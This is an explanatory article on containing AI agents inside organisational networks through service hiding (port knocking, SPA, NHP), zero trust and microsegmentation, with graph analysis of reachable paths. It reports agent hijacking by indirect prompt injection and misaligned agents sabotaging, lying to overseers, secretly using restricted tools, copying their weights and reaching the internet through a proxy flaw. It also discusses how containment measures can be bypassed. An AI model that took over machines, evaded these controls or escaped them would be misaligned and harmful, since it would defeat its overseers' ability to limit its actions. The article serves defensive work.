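# Network invisibility and moving target defense as containment for autonomous AI agents

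## What an agent inside a network can find and reach

Network invisibility and moving target defense are families of security techniques that limit what an intruder can find and use after getting into an organisation's network. Network invisibility stops services from responding to any caller that has not proved its identity. Moving target defense (MTD) repeatedly changes addresses, routes, machines or software, so what an intruder has learned goes out of date. Engineers developed both with human attackers in mind. Organisations now also run AI agents inside their networks. These are AI models that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser and stored credentials. An agent that pursues the wrong goal is in much the same position as an intruder who has already broken in. Containing it means keeping the damage it can do within known limits, even when nobody has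 noticed a problem.

### Services, credentials and firewalls

A machine on a network has an address, a number that other machines use to send it data. One machine can run several services, which are programs that wait for requests, such as a database or a website. Each service listens on its own port, a second number that distinguishes it from other services at the same address. Most services also require a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key, or a token issued by a login system, before they do anything useful. A firewall sits on the path between machines and passes or drops traffic before it reaches a service, usually by rules about which addresses may connect to which ports.

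A caller rejected at a password prompt still learns that the service exists, but if a firewall silently drops the connection before it reaches the service, the caller may learn nothing about what lies behind the firewall.

Intruders seldom break directly into the machine they are after. They usually explore the network to find it, then go through several systems and accounts to reach it, according to *Lateral Movement*, an entry in the catalogue of attacker behaviour kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Reconnaissance means finding out which machines, services and accounts exist before using them. Lateral movement means going from one controlled machine or account to others in the same network. *Discovery*, a companion entry, covers reconnaissance from inside the network and notes that intruders often do it with tools that came with the operating system. This is a problem for a defender who has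 given an agent a command line, because the agent already has those tools and ordinary reasons to use them.

### Hijacked agents and misaligned agents

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, asked industry for advice on securing agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model its tools. The model only produces output such as text. The scaffolding turns some of that output into commands, which run on a machine with a network address, under a user or service account. Other machines on the network cannot distinguish the agent from that machine and account.

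CAISI treats the risk that an uncompromised model pursues misaligned objectives separately from the risks of models that an attacker has compromised through malicious input, poisoned training data or a planted backdoor.

Malicious input is the best-measured of these. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page or a code repository. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final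 message to the user. Every model was hijacked at least once, and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those models date from 2025, and the set-up favoured the attackers, who could read the agent's conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, and make no claim about how often real attacks succeed. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 0.5% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts, and can make many attempts against an agent that reads incoming email all day.

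A misaligned agent can be a threat without any attacker, because training left it with goals that differ from what its developers or users intended. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this the agentic insider threat and argues that no evaluation before deployment can detect it, because such an agent by definition behaves correctly under evaluation. This is too strong as a claim about all misaligned agents, since some presumably fail a test and are never deployed. It is close to a tautology if limited to agents that pass every test, but those are the agents a network has to contain.

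Nobody knows how common misaligned AI agents are. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, lists conduct that researchers have seen from models in experiments, including sabotage, lying to overseers, secretly using a restricted tool and trying to copy their own weights elsewhere. It adds that behaviour in adversarial experiments may not carry over to deployment.

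Hijacked and misaligned agents both count as inside attackers, meaning human or AI attackers that already control a machine or account within the network. The US government definition of insider threat that Pistillo and colleagues adopt is based on authorised access and covers harm that the insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so it fits a hijacked agent with no bad aims of its own as well as a misaligned one. An agent starts with a working machine, valid credentials and often some documentation of the systems around it, whereas a human intruder from outside has to work for a first foothold. The agent's access can be considerable. The US military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, Pistillo and colleagues report, and the agents that personnel build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data.

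How well a defence works depends partly on whether the agent was hijacked or is misaligned. Someone who hijacks an agent from outside may know little about the network and often needs egress (outbound traffic) to get anything back, so blocking egress severely limits that attacker. It does much less against a misaligned agent whose objective lies inside the network, such as altering the code it was supposed to review.

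### Two sets on a graph

A directed graph precisely describes what an agent can reach. Each machine or service is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first is allowed to open a connection to the second. Direction matters because a web server may need to query a database that never needs to connect to the web server.

In an example network of six nodes, the agent runs on machine A. A may contact P, a package mirror, which keeps local copies of public software libraries for other machines to install. A may also contact B, a build server, which assembles and tests programs. P may contact the internet, I. B may contact the code repository, C, and C may contact the database, D.

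```
A → P → I
A → B → C → D
```

A can directly reach only P and B. A firewall administrator who looked only at the rules for A would conclude that the agent has neither internet nor database access.

That conclusion holds only as long as P and B do nothing on the agent's behalf. Write N(x) for the set of nodes that x may contact directly, and let T be the set of machines that the agent could take over or otherwise get to act for it. The reachable set R, everything the agent can act on directly or through other machines and services, is then the smallest set that satisfies two conditions:

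- R contains N(A).
- Whenever a machine x lies in both R and T, R also contains N(x).

R includes P and B, the contacts of whichever of them the agent can take over, the contacts of whichever of those it can take over, and so on until nothing new appears. R depends heavily on T.

| Machines the agent could take over (T) | Reachable set (R) |
|---|---|
| none | P, B |
| P | P, B, I |
| B | P, B, C |
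| C | P, B |
| B and C | P, B, C, D |
| every machine it reaches | P, B, I, C, D |

A weakness in C doesn't harm the defender while B holds, because the agent never gets far enough to use it. But a single failure in P gives the agent a path to the internet.

A transitive path is a route to a forbidden destination that runs through something the agent is allowed to use. The routes from A through P to I and from A through B and C to D are both transitive paths. They are hard to spot in a rule book because each connection has a legitimate purpose. The mirror has to download libraries, and the build server has to fetch the code it builds. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the internet from a test environment in this way, through a flaw in a package registry proxy.

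The discoverable set is everything an agent can learn exists from where it stands. The arrows for discovery differ from the arrows for connection. An agent can discover a service because it answers a connection, or because a settings file or a page of internal documentation names it. If a document on A mentions the database, D is discoverable from A, although A has no direct route to it and may never get one. A machine can also be reachable without being discoverable. A leftover firewall rule might let A connect to a seventh machine that no document mentions and that doesn't reply to unknown senders, so the agent can't tell it from an unused address.

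So neither set contains the other, and an agent can generally use a machine only if it is in both. The sets also tend to grow together. An agent that takes over B at once gains B's connections and whatever it can learn from B's files and logs.

Containment means limiting both the discoverable set and the reachable set. Limiting the reachable set alone would be enough if the defender knew T, but T depends on flaws that nobody has found yet. A defender who wrongly believes that B is safe is better off if the agent cannot find C. Limiting the discoverable set alone is even weaker, because an agent needs to know about P and B to do its job, and its task description may mention other systems.

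Three approaches change these sets. Hiding a service until the caller has proved its identity shrinks the discoverable set. If C responds only to B, it looks like an empty address from A. Granting access narrowly shrinks the reachable set, either by deleting arrows or by limiting what an arrow allows, so that B might be able to read one project in C but change nothing. Moving machines and addresses affects the discoverable set over time, since what an agent learned before the last change stops being useful. Moving them deletes no arrows, because A must still be able to find B for the agent to do its legitimate work.

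### Why the perimeter gave way, and where moving targets came from

The older way to protect a network was to guard its edge. Firewalls separated the organisation from the internet, and a user who had logged in on the inside could reach a broad collection of resources. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US government's reference document on the subject, argues against this approach because once attackers breach the perimeter, nothing hinders their lateral movement. On a graph, such a network has an arrow from nearly every machine to nearly every other. A could contact D directly, so the agent would not need to take over any machine in between. The agent does not have to breach the perimeter, because its owner installs it inside.

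A zero trust network checks every request and grants no access just because a request comes from inside. NIST traces the idea to a US defence project called "black core" and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the name. NIST expects most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defence, so an agent may well be in a network where some areas still grant access based on location.

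Under zero trust, an agent can also still reach whatever its own credentials allow. The trade publication SecurityWeek made this point about insiders, and added that software accounts may be a greater risk than people because they usually log in with a single key, while a person would have to pass a second check. CAISI still lists zero trust among the practices that organisations have begun to adapt for agents, along with least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs.

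Moving target defense was one of five categories of proposals discussed at the National Cyber Leap Year Summit, held in Arlington, Virginia, from 17 to 19 August 2009. NITRD, the US federal programme for computing research, had gathered 238 proposals for changing how computer security works and sorted the promising ones into those categories. The motto for moving target defense was "attacks only work once if at all". Parts of the idea were older, and in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019) find forerunners in the fault-tolerant computing of the 1970s, which ran several different versions of the same program so that one fault would not bring down all of them.

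NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 CoChairs Report* (2009) argues that attackers benefit because addresses, names and software stay the same for long periods, a habit from a time when designers wanted simplicity and did not worry about malicious use. Attackers can watch a system for months, list its weaknesses and use the same attack on many targets. Malware writers had already shown the value of constant change by altering their code faster than defenders could write signatures for it, and the report proposed that defenders adopt the same tactic. It identified the main difficulty as keeping a constantly changing system dependable for its users and maintainable for its owners.

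NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Program Development Framework* describes the benefit as economic, because the attacker has to repeat the reconnaissance for every break-in and can no longer spread the cost of preparation over many targets. The size of that benefit depends on how much work reconnaissance takes. A human team needs days of skilled work, but an agent that can search a network around the clock, from a machine already inside it, may be able to repeat the search with little effort.

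## Hiding services until a caller proves its identity

A firewall that silently drops unwanted traffic hides a service from strangers, but letting the right callers in is difficult. A rule that admits only certain addresses locks out an employee who connects from a hotel. Such a rule doesn't reliably keep attackers out either, according to Linux Journal's *Port Knocking*, because someone from a blocked range of addresses can travel and connect from elsewhere.

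Engineers have proposed port knocking, single-packet authorization and the Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol (NHP), each meant to fix flaws in the one before. In all three, the firewall drops all traffic by default and makes a temporary exception for a caller that has sent some proof of its identity.

### Port knocking

In port knocking, the caller tries to connect to several closed ports in a secret order. The firewall drops every attempt, but a program on the server watches for the sequence. When the sequence arrives, the program opens a port, such as the one for remote login, to the caller's address and closes it later. The server seems to run no services to anyone else. The idea became popular in 2003, and by 2006 an article in the magazine of USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, counted nearly 30 projects based on it.

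Guessing the sequence is slow. Jeanquier's master's thesis, *An Analysis of Port Knocking* (2006), calculates that there are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of just two ports. Trying them all at one per second would take 136 years, and the server's owner would probably notice.

Eavesdropping is a more serious problem because the sequence crosses the network unencrypted and is the same every time, so anyone who can watch the traffic can learn and reuse it. If a legitimate caller's connection attempts arrive out of order, the server ignores the caller without returning an error.

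### Single-packet authorization

Single-packet authorization (SPA) puts the whole proof into one packet, the basic unit of data on a network, and makes each proof valid only once. In Jeanquier's simplest example, the caller runs the current time, its address and a password together through a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The caller sends only the fingerprint. The server has the password and the time and can read the caller's address from the packet, so it can compute the same fingerprint. If the two match and the server has not seen this fingerprint before, it opens the remote-login port to that address for five minutes. Otherwise it does nothing and sends no reply.

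A copied packet is therefore of little use to an eavesdropper. Someone who recorded one could still test guesses at a weak password without contacting the server, so practical systems use long random keys. fwknop, an open-source SPA program, encrypts the packet and adds an authentication code that proves the sender has a secret key. The administrator generates the keys and copies them to the server in advance, as Cipherdyne's *fwknop Quick Start* explains. Rash (2007), who wrote fwknop, described the check against reuse in a patent application, *Method for secure single-packet remote authorization*. The proposed server stores a fingerprint of every valid packet and treats any duplicate as an attack.

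If the SPA program crashes, the firewall usually stays shut and nobody can get in. If it crashes while a port is open, the port may stay open, but usually only to one address, and the caller still has to log in to the service behind it. Jeanquier concludes that an attacker who defeats SPA is no better off than if the server had never used it. This slightly understates the risk, because SPA adds a program that has to process packets from strangers. Vasserman, Hopper and colleagues warned in *SILENTKNOCK* (2007) that certain flaws in that program would give an attacker control of the whole machine.

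The Cloud Security Alliance's *Stealth Mode SDP for Zero Trust Network Infrastructure* (2026) lists several practical problems with SPA. The caller gets no reply, so it has to keep trying to connect without knowing whether the server accepted its packet. The caller's and server's clocks have to roughly agree. SPA hides only a server's ports, so the server's address and name may still be public.

### The software-defined perimeter

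The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, developed the software-defined perimeter (SDP), an architecture built around these protocols. It has client software on the caller's machine, a controller that determines which services each caller may reach, and a gateway in front of the protected services. The caller first authenticates to the controller. If the controller approves the caller, it configures the gateway to admit that caller and sends the caller the gateway's address. The caller and gateway then verify each other's certificates and set up an encrypted tunnel that leads only to the approved services.

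The controller and the gateway have to accept traffic from callers in many places, which makes them targets. The first version of SDP hid them with SPA. But SPA normally checks packets on the machine it protects, so a flood of packets, or a flaw in the checking program, directly affects the controller or gateway. NHP moves the check to a separate server.

### One NHP request, step by step

*Network-Infrastructure Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2026), a draft from April 2026, is the current NHP specification. NHP has three main components: a client on the caller's machine, an NHP server that makes the decisions, and an access controller that operates the firewall in front of the protected service. The draft calls the client "NHP-Agent", but it contains no AI.

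Suppose that in the six-node example the build server, B, needs to fetch code from the repository, C, and that NHP hides C.

1. The client on B sends the NHP server a "knock" message. The encrypted part contains a user identity, a device identity, a fingerprint of the device, the name of the resource it wants (C) and context such as location.
2. The NHP server verifies the sender's key and the time on the message, which the draft recommends should be within 60 seconds of the server's own clock. It then asks the organisation's identity system whether this user and device may reach C.
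3. The identity system replies with the permissions and the limits of the session.
4. If the answer is yes, the NHP server orders the access controller in front of C to open. The order includes B's address, the resource, an expiry time and an access token.
5. The access controller adds the exception to its firewall and confirms.
6. The NHP server sends B the token, the address to connect to and the expiry time.
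7. The client on B presents the token to the access controller and connects to C.

The draft recommends that sessions last four hours by default, though the NHP server can end them early. When the session expires, the access controller closes the firewall again. NHP doesn't encrypt the data that B and C exchange, so they still need TLS, the protocol that secures most websites.

Step 6 gives B the reply that SPA lacks. B learns from it when and where to connect, so it doesn't need C's address beforehand. The client and server identify each other with public-key cryptography, so they no longer have to share a secret. A flaw in the program that reads strangers' packets no longer puts an attacker directly on C's machine, although an attacker who controls the NHP server can order the access controller to open.

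The Cloud Security Alliance notes that the open-source version of NHP uses a faster, one-way key exchange instead of the one the Alliance generally recommends. This gives past traffic weaker protection, because someone who steals the server's long-term key could decrypt knocks recorded earlier.

### A draft that some vendors call a standard

NHP is not an internet standard. Chen's specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can file with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists it as an individual draft with no assigned route to publication. Its intended status is "Informational", so it would not be a standard even if the IETF's editors published it. In April 2026, the IETF opened a mailing list for discussing the draft, but the list belongs to no working group. An earlier text, *Network infrastructure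 Hiding Protocol* (Chen, 2025), states that it is not a standards-track specification.

Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and the April version was due to expire on 25 October 2026. Chen may have renewed it, but public searches in early December 2026 found no later version.

LayerV, which sells an NHP product, nonetheless calls the draft "The IETF Standard" on its page *OpenNHP*. It also promises that products from different vendors will work together and that the specification includes formal security proofs, but the April draft contains no proofs. The draft also differs from the Cloud Security Alliance's description from two months earlier. Message headers are at least 160 bytes in the Alliance's description and 32 bytes in the draft, although the fields that the draft lists add up to only 28. Message type 16 is a request to end access in one document and a log upload in the other.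 A program that followed one document could not communicate with a program that followed the other. LayerV describes the open-source code as ready for production, while the Cloud Security Alliance rates it as early-stage. An organisation can experiment with NHP, but it would be premature to depend on it to contain an agent.

### What stays visible

A service that ignores unauthenticated callers can still be discovered through DNS or certificate logs. The domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses, may list the service. NHP can keep protected services out of public DNS and give their addresses only to authenticated callers. But if an organisation hides a service with SPA and leaves its name in an internal directory, every machine inside can learn that the service exists. The authorities that issue public website certificates also record them in public logs, because major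 browsers reject certificates that are not logged. If a hidden service has such a certificate, its name appears in those logs unless the certificate covers a whole domain without naming individual machines. Certificates from an organisation's own private authority avoid this problem.

NHP reduces the number of exposed machines, but the NHP server must remain findable, and its security matters more as a result. Clients locate it through DNS or a settings file, so an agent on a machine with an NHP client can probably find it too. The server replies only to valid knocks, but the Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that an observer could infer from the timing of replies that something is there. An attacker who takes over the server could learn the location of the gateways and tamper with its decisions. The Alliance recommends isolating the server and monitoring it closely.

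Traffic also gives services away, because anyone who can watch the network sees which machines exchange data, even if encryption hides the content. Wright (2007), in *Concepts*, a mailing-list debate about obscurity, objected that routers along the way often send replies of their own, and that a machine that only ever drops packets also stands out.

Vasserman and colleagues worked out mathematically how much an SPA-like protocol can conceal. They consider an attacker who may watch, insert, delete and reorder traffic, and who has to distinguish two situations. In the "hidden world", the server uses their protocol. In the "plausible world", client and server make ordinary connections, and the server learns whom to admit through some channel that the attacker can't see. The attacker outputs 1 to guess "hidden". The protocol is secure if, for every attacker with limited computing time and a limited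 number of attempts,

Pr[output 1 in the hidden world] − Pr[output 1 in the plausible world] ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. Their program, SilentKnock, meets this definition under standard cryptographic assumptions. It places the proof in parts of a connection's first packet that look random anyway, and adds about 150 microseconds to each connection. But even this definition allows the attacker to see the connections and to work out that the server is choosing whom to admit. SilentKnock conceals how the server decides, and does not hide a service in use from someone who can watch the wire.

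Many networks use address translation, which makes several machines appear from the outside to be one machine with a single address. When the access controller opens a service to one of these machines, it may also open the service to the others. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that the protected service also require a token from each caller, or that the network use IPv6, the newer addressing system, which has enough addresses for every machine to have its own.

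### The case for hiding, and the charge of obscurity

Supporters of NHP argue that AI has made any visible service a target. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Zero Trust Needs to Start at the Session Layer* (2026) says that AI tools can scan millions of machines continuously and adapt when blocked. In a longer paper, the Alliance cites estimates that AI systems can produce working attack code for a newly published flaw in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar. Defenders can't install every fix that fast. But if an attacker can't open a connection to a service, flaws that work before login are out of reach, including those not yet discovered. Starting in August 2025, attackers broke into Oracle E-Business Suite systems through a previously unknown flaw that needed no login. The longer paper argues that NHP would have hidden those systems.

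The argument for hiding services is plausible for business software whose users are all known in advance, and it has become stronger as AI models have improved. Hiding doesn't help a public website, which has to answer strangers. The argument is also based on incidents. Organisers have tested software-defined perimeters against human attackers in public hacking contests, but that doesn't replace testing NHP against AI agents.

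The oldest objection is that hiding is "security through obscurity", a defence that works only until somebody finds out how it works. Gillett (2007), in *Concepts*, replied by comparing it to the encryption that protects websites, which remains secure even though anyone can read how it works, because the keys are secret. Jeanquier borrows an example from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in which a letter hidden somewhere in New York is protected only by obscurity, while one locked in a safe that experts have examined and failed to open is secure. Hiding that safe as well only makes the thief's job harder.

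The reply works for SPA and NHP but not for plain port knocking, because anyone watching the traffic can see the secret. Vasserman and colleagues draw a similar distinction between flawed versions and the concept itself, and add that revealing a service can only help an attacker. Because access depends on keys, hiding a service does not protect it from an attacker who has them.

### An agent that holds valid keys

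An AI agent inside a network will often have valid keys. Chen lists compromised machines with valid credentials and insiders with legitimate access among the threats that NHP does not protect against. Hiding conceals only the services for which the agent has no usable key. An agent running on a machine with a legitimate client can discover any service visible to that client.

The agent may not need to look for the keys. StealthDNS, an NHP tool that the draft describes, runs in the background and knocks automatically whenever a program on the machine looks up a protected name. Existing programs therefore need no changes, but the tool may knock for the agent just as it does for the user's browser. NHP also lets a client ask the server for a list of resources, so the agent may get an inventory without scanning, depending on how the server answers. The draft recommends storing keys in special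 hardware, which prevents the agent from copying them elsewhere but not from using them on that machine.

In the six-node example, suppose NHP hides P, B, C and D, and each machine has keys only for the services it normally contacts. The agent starts on A.

| Machines whose keys the agent can use | Hidden services it can open |
|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | P, B |
| A and B | P, B, C |
| A, B and C | P, B, C, D |

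These are the same services the agent could reach under the firewall rules alone. Where those rules are strict, C looks like an empty address from A with or without NHP. NHP helps more in a network with loose rules, where A can open a connection to almost any machine. Without NHP, an agent scanning from A would find C and D and could try any flaw that works before login. With NHP it finds neither, which supports the Cloud Security Alliance's claim that hiding hinders lateral movement. The Alliance goes too far when it says that NHP eliminates the paths for lateral movement, because taking over B still gives the agent the keys to C.

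NHP also does not block the path from A through P to the internet, and a document on A that mentions the database still reveals that D exists. If A and B share an address, as two containers on one physical machine might, B's knock may open C to the agent for up to four hours.

NHP is still useful even when the agent has keys, because it logs the user, device, resource and decision for each request. If the agent on A requests access to C and the server refuses, the defender can see which identity made the request. The log is much more useful if the agent has its own identity. If it uses the identity of the employee who started it, its requests look like the employee's, and it can reach everything the employee is allowed to reach. A separate identity with permission for only P and B fixes both problems, but the protection then comes mainly from the narrow permission, which an organisation can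 enforce without hiding any services.

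## Checking every connection: zero trust and microsegmentation

A narrow permission protects a network only if something enforces it whenever the agent opens a connection. NIST's reference document on zero trust divides this enforcement among three components. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the path between the caller and the service. The policy enforcement point, often a gateway directly in front of the service, handles the traffic and blocks whatever the administrator has not approved. These components communicate over a control network that ordinary machines cannot reach directly.

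### One request from an agent

Suppose the agent on machine A needs the build server, B, to test some code. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point consists of a small program on A and a gateway in front of B. The program on A intercepts the connection attempt and sends the request to the administrator, which passes it to the engine. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs its decision. If it approves, the administrator gives the program and the gateway what they need to find and authenticate each other, such as an address, a port and a session key. Encrypted traffic then flows until the work is finished, the session times out or the administrator closes it because of a security alert.

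This is much like an NHP request, but NIST describes in more detail how the engine decides. The engine can look up the account and its permissions, the software versions and missing patches on A, the conditions that B's owners have set, and reports of current attacks. A strict engine grants access only if every condition holds. A scoring engine weights each kind of evidence and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold for that service. Scoring is more flexible, but good evidence of one kind can make up for bad evidence of another. An agent on a well-maintained server will always score well on patches and software versions, which could offset a poor score for unusual behaviour.

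Most of this evidence concerns the machine and the account, so a hijacked agent that uses its own key from its usual server looks the same on those measures as it did before. Time of day is a useful clue when an accountant logs in at 3 a.m., but it means little for software that runs around the clock.

NIST's principles require a decision for each session, so "every request is checked" is also a slight exaggeration. Approval for one service does not carry over to another, but the caller may have authenticated only "sometime recently", and the organisation's policy determines when to check again. Possible triggers include elapsed time, a request for a new resource, an attempt to change something, and unusual activity. An agent can send thousands of commands in one session. If it reads a planted instruction halfway through, the session stays open until one of those triggers applies.

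### Giving software an identity of its own

A password in a settings file is not enough to give an agent an identity separate from that of the employee who started it, because any program that can read the file can use the password.

The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists SPIFFE as one possible solution. SPIFFE is a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, or running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. An administrator first registers a description of each workload, such as "the program from this container image, run by this account, is the code-review agent". A SPIRE component on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. When a workload requests its identity, that component uses information from the operating system to match the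 workload to a registered description, then supplies a short-lived certificate. The workload presents this certificate to B's gateway.

SPIRE can establish which program is running but not whether the agent is fixing a bug or following an attacker's instructions, because the container image is the same in both cases.

Agents also usually act for somebody. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give a program limited access through a token instead of a password. A cautious engine would allow a request only if both the employee and the agent have permission to make it. This prevents the agent from using a senior employee's full access, and a junior employee from using the agent's. Booth and colleagues point out that an agent can still combine several sources into an answer more sensitive than any one of them, which the user may not be entitled to see.

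### What agencies and companies advise

Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. A payroll program makes the same few connections every month, so an administrator can list them. An agent's connections depend on its task, so the administrator has to write new rules for each task or one set broad enough for all of them.

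The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by one of its authors (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed it in October 2026 with a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI. NIST therefore has a detailed zero trust model from 2020 but no finished guide to applying it to agents.

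Companies gave CAISI more definite advice, which the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises. Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others want each agent to have a unique, verifiable identity, limited permissions, and credentials that a defender can revoke at machine speed. Okta and Cloudflare have a commercial interest in this advice because they sell products for managing identity and access. It is still sensible, since a defender has to identify an agent to cut off that agent alone.

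The strictest advice comes from security agencies. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) published joint guidance with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The full text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The NSA is part of the US defence department, so this advice fits awkwardly with GenAI.mil, where military agents may handle sensitive data.

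### Microsegments and egress allowlists

Microsegmentation divides a network so finely that each workload may connect only to specified other workloads. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that divides a data centre's single shared segment so that each server communicates only with the servers it needs for its work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2026) describes the aim as reducing unnecessary reachability.

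Defenders can enforce these rules in network equipment, in software on each machine, or in the systems that run containers and virtual machines. A firewall on A is convenient, but an agent with a command line may be able to change the firewall's rules if it gains administrator rights on A. Defenders should therefore enforce rules meant to contain the agent somewhere it does not control. CISA's similar but more general advice is that defenders should work out how an attacker could bypass their chosen method, and monitor that route if they cannot block it.

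An egress allowlist applies the same principle to outbound traffic. It lists the outside destinations that a machine may contact, and the firewall blocks all others. The alternative, a blocklist, requires the defender to think of every harmful destination in advance.

Many agents need at least one outside connection because their model runs in a provider's data centre. The defender can have a separate machine communicate with the model, so that A, which runs the agent's commands, needs no internet access. If A does need internet access, the allowlist limits where A can connect but not what it does there. For example, a website allowed for software downloads may also accept uploads from A.

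To write such lists, CISA recommends identifying what each system depends on, partly by watching its existing traffic, and then testing the new rules in a permissive mode that reports violations without blocking them. This works less well for agents, because traffic records show what an agent did, which may differ from what it needed to do, and its tasks may change from month to month. If the agent was already misbehaving, an administrator who copies its observed connections into the allowlist will allow the misbehaviour to continue.

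### The six-node network with fewer arrows

The example network began with these connections:

```
A → P → I
A → B → C → D
```

P is the package mirror, I is the internet, C is the code repository and D is the database. The reachable set, R, depends on T, the machines the agent could take over or get to act for it. Since nobody knows T, a careful defender should calculate the worst case, in which the agent can take over every machine it reaches. R then contains everything reachable from A by following arrows.

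| Change to the network | R if every machine holds | R in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| none | P, B | P, B, I, C, D |
| remove the link from A to B | P | P, I |
| replace P with a read-only copy that has no outbound access | P, B | P, B, C, D |
| both changes | P | P |

Removing the link from A to B protects the repository and the database, but P still leads to the internet. Replacing P alone closes that route but leaves the one through B. After both changes, the agent can reach only P, even if P has a serious undiscovered flaw. P has no outgoing arrows, so taking it over gives the agent no new connections. The two columns therefore match, and the defender no longer needs to guess T.

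Both changes have drawbacks. The agent can no longer use B to build and test code. If its job requires that, the defender could give it a second build server that has a copy of the code and can't contact C. The worst case would then be P and the new server. The package copy also can't fetch new libraries on request, so the agent has to wait for another machine to deliver approved ones to the copy.

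The calculation also assumes that the firewall enforces every missing arrow, and that nothing harmful travels along a connection that someone else opened.

### Shared services and broad rules

In practice, most machines also need to reach a name server, a login service, a time server and somewhere to send logs. Suppose that, after both changes, A sends its logs to a collector, L, which is allowed to contact the repository to record activity there. The worst case grows from P to P, L, C and D, although nobody gave the agent access to code or data. A collector that serves only agents and cannot open its own connections would limit the worst case to P and L.

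Data can also flow against the direction of an arrow. If B installs packages from P, the arrow runs from B to P, but an agent that could alter the packages on P might still affect what B runs. So the copy in the example has to be read-only as well as cut off from the internet. OpenAI also redesigned its research network after its package proxy failed.

Rules broader than the task let an agent reach machines it doesn't need, even when no machine has a flaw. Suppose an administrator puts B, C and D into one "development" segment and allows A to connect to that segment. A can now open connections to the repository and the database directly, so R contains P, B, C and D. Broad segments are tempting because a network of n machines has n(n − 1) possible connections, counting each direction separately, or 999,000 for a thousand machines. CISA acknowledges that fine segments are harder to develop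 and maintain, while coarse ones leave more room for lateral movement.

NIST compares the area behind an enforcement point to an airport departure lounge, where everyone who has passed security is trusted equally. It recommends making that area as small as possible. NIST also warns that a gateway in front of a group of services may let callers discover services they have no permission to use.

### Rules that go out of date

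A correct set of rules can become wrong even if no one changes the agent's own permissions. If an administrator lets P send performance data to a monitoring server, and that server can contact every machine, the worst case for A grows from reaching one service to reaching nearly the whole network. The person who approves the new rule sees only a link between P and a monitoring tool, which looks harmless.

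CISA recommends defining and testing segmentation rules as part of the software deployment process, and reviewing them periodically. A useful test for an agent is to recalculate which machines it could reach in the worst case after each proposed change, and reject the change if they include a forbidden destination. This graph search visits each machine and connection at most once, so it is fast even for a large network. Keeping the graph accurate is harder, and the search can miss a forbidden destination if a connection was left out.

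Administrators tend to face more pressure to loosen access rules than to tighten them. NIST expects a new zero trust system to refuse some legitimate requests until administrators have adjusted it. People complain when they can't do their work, but an unnecessary permission usually bothers nobody until an attacker uses it.

Large organisations find even the planning difficult. The US Government Accountability Office's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) reports that 17 of the 22 civilian agencies reviewed had not fully addressed selected federal guidance in their zero trust plans by August 2026. Officials blamed limited staff and funding, among other things. Gaps in a plan don't necessarily mean the network has gaps too. Red teams, who are hired to attack real organisations, are better placed to find those.

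### When the enforcement point fails

Zero trust concentrates control over access in a few components. An attacker who controls the policy administrator could approve access that the rules forbid, and a legitimate human administrator could do the same by mistake. NIST recommends monitoring these components and logging every change to their configuration. The separate control network prevents the agent on A from contacting the policy engine or the policy administrator directly. But the enforcement point has to communicate with both A and the policy administrator, so it is an obvious place for an attacker to try to cross from one network to the other.

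How much the agent gains from taking over an enforcement point depends on what that point controls. If one central firewall enforces every rule, taking it over may open all the blocked connections at once. If each service has its own gateway, a failure at P's gateway may expose only P, but the organisation has more gateways to update. Identical gateways can also share a flaw.

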